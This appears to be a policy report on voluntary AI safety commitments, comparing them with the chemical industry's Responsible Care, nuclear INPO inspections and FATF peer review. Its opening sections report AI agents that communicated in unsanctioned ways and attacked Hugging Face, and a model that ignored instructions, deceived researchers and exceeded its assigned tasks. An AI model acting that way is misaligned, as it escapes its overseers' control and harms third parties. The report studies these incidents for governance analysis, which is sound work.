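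After the attack, OpenAI let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Allowing this was unusually open for a technology company, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. They were therefore not asked whether managers had missed warnings or whether OpenAI had kept its commitments. Redwood Research explains that nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been communicating in unsanctioned ways since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

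No pledge required OpenAI to invite them. The most likely motive is publicity, since the victim was a well-known company and OpenAI needed someone credible to explain what had happened. Fear of liability may also have contributed to the invitation, and perhaps just as much to the limits on the investigation.

### Two models held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement, particularly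 at working without human help.

This is the clearest recent case of a company giving up a product after a safety test, which is what defenders of voluntary commitments hope for. But Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Seoul thresholds concern severe risks, and a model can deceive its testers without reaching one. The pledges may have helped make such testing normal, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI shelved the model to keep a promise to a government.

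OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and its lawyers could have foreseen a case like the one California brought in November over that attack. Business customers are unlikely to want an agent that ignores instructions, so caution also largely served OpenAI's commercial interests. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's own policy is the best single explanation for the decision, but having other models to sell probably made the decision easier.

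Anthropic's case is different because it involved a model that did not yet exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so test results for the new model could not have triggered the delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, which makes liability a weaker explanation than in OpenAI's case.

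Anthropic's policy did not appear to require it either, since the company had removed the pause commitment nine months earlier. Publicity may have played a part. Anthropic had been criticized for that change, and in July the Future of Life Institute had urged the company to reverse it. Amodei may also have thought the company needed more time, which would be consistent with his years of warnings about catastrophic risks. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these motives.

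Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors had not promised to wait.

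## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI safety promises are too recent to show long-term effects, but older industries have longer records. In the American chemical industry, researchers compared companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that stayed out. Members did not cut pollution any faster, though they may have had fewer accidents. American nuclear operators, who faced regular inspections and a regulator that could close a plant, seem to have done better.

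### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry suffered for it, because most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

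King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which looks a lot like the Hiroshima Code. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. A board member of the industry's association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so over Responsible Care.

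King and Lenox could test the programme because a federal agency had collected reports of toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. To avoid rating a plant as dirty just because it was large, they estimated how much a plant of its size and type would normally emit each year, then measured how far its emissions were above or below that level.

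Firms that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990 the members improved more slowly than the non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Their evidence that the programme slowed progress is therefore weak, but they found no sign that it helped members improve.

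The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A trade association could truthfully have advertised that figure, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, and the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members, which would be a benefit its designers did not intend.

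### Why poor performers join

A company with a bad record has good reasons to join a scheme that expels nobody. It is the most likely target for lawsuits, campaigns and inspections, and membership makes it look more like its competitors. After an accident, it can argue that it was following accepted practice. It may also have the most to learn from other members. But once joining has eased the pressure, it has less reason to spend money on improving. A cleaner company gains less from joining, and the other members benefit from its reputation.

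King and Lenox found no surge of dirty firms joining the programme after 1990, or of clean firms leaving it. The problem existed from the start and did not get worse.

AI pledges show a little of the same pattern. Z.ai and Mistral remain Seoul signatories despite missing the deadline for a safety framework. But Meta and xAI have not joined the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, perhaps because being listed there is not yet valuable enough to serve as cover.

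### More pollution, fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to correct for this by looking at each firm's other plants. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so pollution there is a better guide to the effect of membership.

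In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several estimates, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised total toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

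A simple comparison would have favoured Responsible Care. According to the early version, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. The unfavourable result therefore depends heavily on the correction, which assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the firm's others. That is debatable, since engineers at different plants may share solutions. But if they do, the method would probably make Responsible Care look better than it was.

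*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby. If this is right, voluntary AI commitments should work better against failures that hurt the developer or its customers, such as an agent deleting a client's files, than against a model helping someone harm a third party.

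From 2005, the chemical association required its members to be certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

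These results suggest that audits may not fix the Hiroshima reports. The original Responsible Care codes prescribed management practices, which a company could follow without reducing its emissions. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a developer red-teams its models as it says it does and still not know whether the models are safe.

### Inspection by competitors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

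The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site for two weeks. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest came on loan from the industry, some for just that inspection. Those short-term evaluators could not work for the utility they were inspecting. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

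INPO still grades plants from 1 to 5, though it now also monitors them continuously and sends smaller teams on some visits. It has about 375 staff and an operating budget of about $110 million, according to the industry chapter of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO's findings affect what its members pay for insurance. If a utility ignores the findings, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

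INPO had never had to suspend a member by the time of its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The chemical association had not expelled any members either, so the number of expulsions does not explain why INPO seems to have worked better. INPO could find out which members were doing badly, and a suspended utility would have had trouble getting insurance.

INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which carries out its own inspections. If a utility fails to report a violation, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

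In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. But these are INPO's own figures, and every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Stricter regulation and more experienced operators could explain part of the improvement. Inspections also missed some problems. In 2002 INPO had to warn its members about damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it linked to the plant's poor safety culture. INPO plausibly made plants safer, but nobody has tested its effect as thoroughly as that of Responsible Care.

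INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, arguing that staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors. Company reports under the Hiroshima Reporting Framework are public, but nobody inspects the companies. INPO's approach probably finds more problems, but the public has to trust that someone fixes them.

### Regulators in the background

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep that promise.

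The finding about threats casts some doubt on the idea that governments should frighten companies into making pledges. Steady surveillance seems to help, but a company that makes a promise under threat may never have wanted to keep it. AI companies made their 2023 White House commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions, which favours compliance, but nobody then monitored them closely.

The oil spill inquiry gives two examples of what can happen when a regulator relies on voluntary measures. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, and four years later the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities also adopted a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, and the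 Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

### Peer pressure on governments

The G7 itself created one of the strongest soft-law regimes. In 1989 its leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. The FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, but assessors from other governments visit each country and publish a report on its laws and how well they work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and the worst cases on a "black list". Foreign banks often check transactions with listed countries more carefully, which makes business there slower and more expensive. The United Arab Emirates, for example, went on the grey list in March 2022 and came off it in February 2024 after a programme of reforms.

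Governments plainly care about the list, but it is harder to say whether money laundering has fallen, because nobody can measure it well. Countries tend to score better for having the right laws than for getting results from them. The FATF also has less power over large economies. It has never listed the United States, although in 2016 its assessors found American rules on company ownership seriously deficient. The same limit would matter for AI, since most leading developers are American.

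The OECD's reviews of foreign bribery carry no comparable economic penalty. They are based on a binding treaty in force since 1999, but no international court punishes governments that neglect their duties under it. Examiners from other member countries lead each review, and the government under review cannot block the report. In 2008 the reviewers sharply criticised the United Kingdom for its outdated bribery law, after British prosecutors dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010, and the reviews were probably one cause among several. Elsewhere they have achieved less, and some countries have gone many years without punishing anyone for bribing foreign officials.

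The OECD therefore knows how to run a demanding peer review. It could review how each government applies the AI Principles in the same way, if those governments agreed.

### Which conditions the AI commitments meet

Four conditions seem to matter in these cases:

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FATF | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect | No | Yes, regularly | Yes, assessors from other governments | Occasionally, with the company's consent |
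| Failure is costly | Expulsion possible, never used | Higher insurance costs, possible suspension | Public listing, stricter checks by banks | Possible removal from a web page |
| A law or regulator stands behind the scheme | Environmental law, but no regulator checked the programme | Yes | National banking rules | In some jurisdictions |
| One member's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |

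The AI commitments are weakest on inspections and penalties. The closest thing to an INPO inspection was the brief visit METR and Redwood Research made to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The penalties are even weaker, because a developer that lost its place on the OECD's list would keep its customers and insurance.

The third condition is partly met. The European Union has its AI Act, and the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act, though that order was not a response to a broken promise. The NRC is useful to INPO because both work on the same problem and INPO reports violations to it. No regulator has that relationship with the Hiroshima Code.

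Shared damage is the hardest condition to judge. A catastrophe caused by one developer's model could lead to strict laws for all developers, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety. After a smaller failure, though, competitors may gain customers. When California sued over the Hugging Face attack, it sued OpenAI, not the whole industry. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. AI developers, by contrast, compete hard, and Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its promise to pause.

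Shared damage alone isn't enough to make self-regulation work either. Chemical companies had a common reputation, but a trade association can protect that through public relations instead of by reducing pollution. King and Lenox suspect that effective self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can both investigate and punish. AI developers might accept government institutes or independent testers in that role more readily than a rival's engineers, who would see their trade secrets.

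### Limits of the comparison

Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because the law made chemical plants report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. There is no equivalent public register for AI companies, and it is unclear what one would contain. A pound of arsenic is the same at every plant, but nobody knows how to add up the risks of a model that deceives its testers and a model that can help with a biological weapon. The worst outcomes may also be so rare that ten years without one would reveal little about which companies were careful.

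AI also changes faster than these industries. King and Lenox had ten years of data on plants that made much the same products throughout. An AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, so a practice that worked on the old model may fail on the new one before anyone has evaluated it. Nuclear inspectors could compare a plant with well-run plants of a similar design, while AI researchers still disagree about what counts as adequate testing.

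AI developers could still use some of the nuclear industry's methods. The industry tracks emergency shutdowns, which, unlike disasters, happen often enough to count and indicate how well a plant is run. AI developers could count security breaches, or cases in which an agent acts without permission. They would need a common definition of each incident, and readers would have to interpret the totals carefully. King and Lenox worried that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. An AI developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them all could likewise appear more dangerous than one that hardly looks.

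## Whether the commitments favour large developers over small ones

A voluntary code could protect large AI developers if smaller rivals could not afford to comply and customers began to insist on compliance. There is little evidence that the G7 code has had this effect. A report under it takes a few hours to write, and buyers rarely seem to require one. Japan's government comes closest to requiring one, because it now expects its AI suppliers to declare that they follow related voluntary guidelines. The best evidence that rules can help large companies comes from a binding privacy law, but the newest AI laws reserve their heaviest duties for the largest models or companies.

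### The argument step by step

The entry-barrier argument runs as follows:

1. Complying with a code has fixed costs, which are about the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. Large companies can therefore bear these costs more easily.
3. Customers, governments, insurers or investors come to expect compliance.
4. Small companies that cannot comply lose business or never enter the market.

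Some invented figures show how uneven the burden could be. If a report cost $50,000 to prepare, it would take 2.5% of annual revenue at a firm that earns $2 million and 0.0001% at a company that earns $50 billion. If buyers also expected a security programme costing $5 million a year, the large company would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while the small firm would need more than twice its revenue.

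But a firm with $2 million in revenue is probably building an application on someone else's model, and much of the Hiroshima Code does not apply to it. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI needs hundreds of millions of dollars for computing alone, so even the $5 million programme would be a minor expense. The argument is strongest for companies in between, such as a developer that trains smaller models for one language or industry.

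### The cost of a report and the cost of the practices

The reports themselves are cheap to produce. The OECD estimates that one takes three to four hours, which would cost less than $1,000 even at $200 an hour, although a company may spend much longer gathering information and getting approval. The cost also rises somewhat with company size, since a large company has more to describe. In Bogen and colleagues' table, the median report was 18 pages for large organisations and 13.5 for the six smaller ones. The report from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, was 22 pages, more than twice as long as Anthropic's.

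Small firms still face some obstacles. Bogen and colleagues heard that the open-ended questions took time because companies had to decide what to include, and that small firms may lack staff who know the policy background. Firms that build on other companies' models often cannot answer questions about training data, because their suppliers have that information. The OECD (2026) simplified the second version of the questionnaire and adapted it to different roles, which should reduce both problems.

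Following the code's practices can cost a company far more than reporting on them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guide for Japanese companies, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), summarises a Canadian government toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. The toolkit identifies three of the code's 11 actions as particularly hard for these firms: assessing risks before a system goes into use, watching for incidents afterwards, and contributing to technical standards. Standards work can take up staff time for a year, which a company with one engineer can hardly spare.

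The toolkit's advice could also unintentionally harm small AI vendors. The toolkit recommends that small firms reduce their risks by choosing vendors whose products comply with AI standards, and it points them to lists of vetted providers. This advice is sensible for a small firm that cannot test a model itself, but if many buyers follow it, small vendors that are not on the lists could lose sales.

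### Who requires compliance

An optional report can keep developers out of the market only if buyers ask for it. Governments are the most likely to ask, because they buy a lot of software and have endorsed the G7 texts.

Japan has gone furthest in this direction. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) sets rules for ministries that buy generative AI, most of which took effect on 1 September 2026. The first of the 33 requirements in its checklist is that a supplier can declare that it understands and addresses the common principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary. Ministries should in principle include this requirement in their specifications, so a company that refused to make the declaration could lose a government contract.

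The connection with the G7 is looser. According to the OECD, Japanese officials drew on the results of the Hiroshima Process, among other sources, when they wrote the first edition in 2025. But none of the 33 requirements mentions a Hiroshima report. This could change. The minutes in the Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* record a suggestion that the government clarify how its principles relate to the Hiroshima Reporting Framework.

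For now, Japan's requirement looks like a low barrier. The Digital Agency suggests a completed checklist from the business guidelines as evidence of compliance, which requires staff time but not an outside audit. Ministries can drop requirements that do not suit a project, and the agency warns that applying all of them to a small trial could be excessive. The agency's other rules help newcomers. Ministries are to give start-ups credit when they evaluate bids, and suppliers must design their systems so that a ministry can switch to another vendor, which makes it harder for an established supplier to lock the government in.

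Japan's general security rules may be a bigger obstacle for small firms. Ministries should normally choose cloud services for confidential information from a list of services that have passed a government security assessment. A small developer that sells its model through a listed cloud platform does not need to register the model separately. This saves money, but the developer depends on the platform's owner, which is probably a much larger company.

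Insurers and investors could also enforce a code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This shows that such enforcement is possible, though AIUC-1 is not a G7 standard. Rewards for Hiroshima reports were probably still rare in January 2026, because Bogen and colleagues saw a need to recommend them.

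Informal pressure is harder to rule out. The companies that reported partly to reassure business customers evidently thought those customers cared about reporting. A start-up might lose a sale because a cautious buyer preferred a supplier on the OECD's list, and nobody outside the two companies would know.

### Small organisations that reported anyway

Large organisations dominated the first round of Hiroshima reports. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. None had between ten and 49, a common size for a start-up. The six smaller organisations were:

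| Organisation | Country | Size | Pages in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYP.ai | Germany | Medium | 27 |
| MGOIT | Romania | Micro | 22 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | Medium | 14 |
| West Lake Research & Education Service | United States | Micro | 13 |
| ABEJA | Japan | Medium | 10 |
| Data Privacy and AI | Germany | Micro | 9 |

This is weak evidence for a barrier. Most AI developers of any size did not report, and nobody knows how many small companies considered reporting and gave up because of the cost. Small firms may also have thought the system was not meant for them. Some specialised companies told Bogen and colleagues that they saw it mainly as a forum for foundation model developers.

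It is also weak evidence against a barrier. The six include a school and a consultancy, and none is a well-known competitor of the largest developers. The category of large organisations is too broad to help much, because it includes AI21 and Preferred Networks as well as Google and Microsoft.

Some small organisations wrote detailed, audit-style reports that cited several standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed useful information with advertising. The system let these firms appear in the same public list as Google and OpenAI at little expense. Customers have usually heard of Google but may know nothing about a firm with eight employees, so a credible report could help the smaller company more. But the OECD doesn't verify the reports, so an honest small firm may find it hard to stand out from one that exaggerates.

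Interest among smaller companies seems to be growing. The OECD's list of organisations that pledged to use the new questionnaire includes French start-ups such as H Company and Jimini AI alongside Amazon and Microsoft. A pledge doesn't guarantee that a company will report, but the start-ups evidently did not expect the cost to be prohibitive.

### Size and the White House scores

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest on the White House commitments. Their existing practices may have fitted the commitments better, but they may also have had more staff to do the work and write about it.

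The scores of the other ten companies suggest that size was not the main reason. Averaging Wang and colleagues' individual scores gives about 40% for six large companies outside the forum (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) and about 38% for four smaller AI companies (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI). Apple came last despite being one of the richest companies in the world, while Anthropic, with a tiny fraction of its workforce, came second.

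A company's type of business explains these results better than its resources do. Anthropic mainly trains general-purpose models, the subject of the commitments, while Apple mainly sells devices. Members may also have learned from one another, since the forum publishes technical reports partly intended to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

Commitments based on the leading developers' existing practices still cost those developers less to follow than they cost a newcomer. But this disadvantage would hurt the newcomer only if someone rewarded compliance, and the White House attached no contract or subsidy to its commitments.

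### Market concentration after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that rules can shift business towards large companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR lets regulators fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for serious breaches. Most websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and each vendor that handles personal data adds to a website's legal risk.

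*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. A week afterwards, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and much of the increase came from larger relative shares for Google and Facebook. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors.

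Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, which followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Vendors of all sizes lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites that the law did not bind also reduced their use of vendors.

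These results support the step in the argument that is hard to establish for voluntary codes, because here customers chose which vendors to keep. Website owners worried about fines dropped some vendors and tended to keep the big ones. This does not prove that small vendors could not afford to comply. Website owners may have trusted Google more, or found its services harder to replace.

The GDPR is a limited comparison for AI commitments, because a customer whose AI supplier ignores the Hiroshima Code does not risk a fine and so has much less reason to switch to a well-known supplier. But the change among websites outside the GDPR's reach suggests that expectations can spread further than legal duties. People also benefited from the GDPR, since fewer companies were tracking them.

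### Size thresholds in AI law

Legislators who wrote AI laws tried to avoid burdening small developers. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the governor signed in September 2025, both use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide who has the heaviest duties:

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
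| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes a "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million a year, for the most demanding duties |
| Duties on developers below the top tier | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Basic transparency reports and incident reports if the model passes the computing threshold; otherwise none |

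California's computing threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Both thresholds are measured in operations, which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplying two numbers. California's revenue test also protects a start-up that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has few sales.

The AI Act protects small models more than small companies. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold has the same basic duties as Google. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, a French company far smaller than its American rivals, passed the threshold with its Large 2 model in 2024. The act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, whatever the developer's size, but small firms get some relief, including lower maximum fines and priority access to supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes.

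Exempting small developers can leave dangerous models unregulated. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024 partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A computing threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Legislators can lower the threshold to cover more of the dangerous models, but the law would then cover more small companies too.

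Unlike these laws, the Hiroshima Code sets no computing or revenue threshold, so a large customer that used it as a purchasing checklist could apply it to a supplier of any size. A statute with clear exemptions could then be easier on a start-up than a voluntary code, although critics of entry barriers usually complain about statutes.

### The accusations and the replies

The best-known accusations date from October 2023, when governments were preparing the Hiroshima Code and the summit at Bletchley Park. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were spreading fear that AI could cause human extinction. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for damaging laws. Ng also runs AI Fund, which builds and invests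 in AI start-ups that such laws could harm.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting a "regulatory capture of the AI industry", and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time and had an obvious interest in keeping that legal. LeCun did not include Meta in the accusation, although it had signed the White House commitments that July along with the three men's companies.

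Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said it was important to start discussing the risks early. In May of that year, OpenAI had written that start-ups and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. Shortly before, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

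OpenAI's proposed exemption partly addresses the complaint, because most small companies would not have needed a licence. But a company about to catch up with OpenAI would have needed one, and a self-interested OpenAI would most want to stop that competitor. Requiring a licence could still be justified if models above the threshold were dangerous enough, so we can't tell from the proposal whether OpenAI wanted safety, protection from rivals or both.

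David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. He wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. Sacks had co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and the administration he worked for wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

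Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. He added that Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. Both points have merit, but Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, and not every state bill has such an exemption. The start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are also customers rather than competitors, so Anthropic could want many of them and still want few competitors.

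All three critics were mainly attacking laws and licences, not voluntary codes. The companies' conduct also fits the accusation poorly in at least one important case. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed or criticised SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models. If they had wanted legislation to hold back small rivals, they might have been expected to support it, although the bill largely spared small developers and so offered large companies little protection from them. Their opposition is easier to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation.

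### Developers of open-weight models

Parts of the commitments assume that a developer keeps control of its model. This is a problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It differs from the problem small firms face, and some open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, are among the largest companies in the world.

Under the Hiroshima Code, for example, developers should watch for misuse after release and deal with it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can read suspicious requests, block a user or withdraw the model. Once a company has published the weights, it usually cannot see how people use them and cannot get the copies back, however much money it has. The code's provision on securing weights also fits open models poorly, since it can protect the weights only until the developer releases them.

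Under the more careful White House text, companies committed to protect only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could publish Llama without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues still gave Meta zero on this commitment, for lack of public evidence. The three points available would have raised its total from 67% to 77%, level with Google. Even without them, Meta shared fifth place, so a company could publish weights and still score well overall.

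A heavier burden on open-weight developers may sometimes be justified, for example when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer cannot undo the release, and users can often remove the model's safeguards by training it further. But open models let outside researchers study safety directly, and let small companies build products without paying a large developer or depending on its terms. A rule that restricted all open models would lose these benefits even where the model was harmless.

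Governments treat open models inconsistently. The AI Act excuses their developers from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. SB 53 makes no exception for open models, while the framework the White House completed in August 2026 exempts them from review. An open-weight developer could therefore face stricter expectations than a closed competitor in one place and none in another.

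The clearest potential barrier in the Hiroshima system is nationality rather than size or openness. The OECD's eligibility rule appears to exclude developers in China and the United Arab Emirates. If a large buyer began to require a Hiroshima report, open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute could not supply one, no matter how careful they were or how much they spent.

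## Whether voluntary commitments delay or replace legislation

Voluntary commitments can reduce support for legislation, at least in experiments. Some governments and companies have also proposed AI codes or pledges as an alternative to binding rules, as France, Germany and Italy did unsuccessfully in Europe in 2023. In the United States, companies have signed several pledges while Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but it might not have passed one without the pledges either.

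### Why signing can pay

Displacement occurs when a voluntary commitment makes binding law less likely, later or weaker. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue that because campaigning for a law takes time and money, an industry can improve its conduct just enough that its critics no longer think a campaign is worthwhile.

In a simplified version of their idea, a law would cost a company L, and keeping a pledge would cost it V. The chance that the law passes is p if the company makes no pledge and q if it does. The company's expected cost is then pL without the pledge and V + qL with it, so signing lowers the expected cost if V is less than (p − q)L.

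Suppose a law would cost a company 100, a voluntary pledge costs 10, and signing the pledge cuts the chance of the law from 50% to 20%. The company's expected cost is 50 without the pledge and 30 with it (10 for the pledge and 20 for the law), so signing saves it an expected 20. Signing would be worthwhile for the company as long as the pledge cost less than 30. This holds whether or not the company sincerely wants to be safer, so a profitable pledge is not evidence of bad faith.

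One company can rarely make legislation less likely on its own, and if it did, its competitors would benefit without committing to anything. Companies therefore have a reason to sign voluntary commitments together. A government that invites them all to the same talks makes this easier, even if it only wants them to be safer.

### When the public loses

Suppose a pledge lowers the chance of a law from 50% to 20%. Suppose also that the law would produce 100 units of safety and the pledge 20, and that the law would replace the pledge. Expected safety is then 50 units without the pledge and 36 with it (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20). The pledge would have to produce at least 37.5 units, rather than 20, to leave the public no worse off.

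If the pledge instead made a law likelier, for example by showing legislators that safety testing is practical, the result would be very different:

| Scenario | Chance of a law | Company's expected cost | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Pledge makes a law less likely | 20% | 30 | 36 |
| Pledge makes a law likelier | 60% | 70 | 68 |

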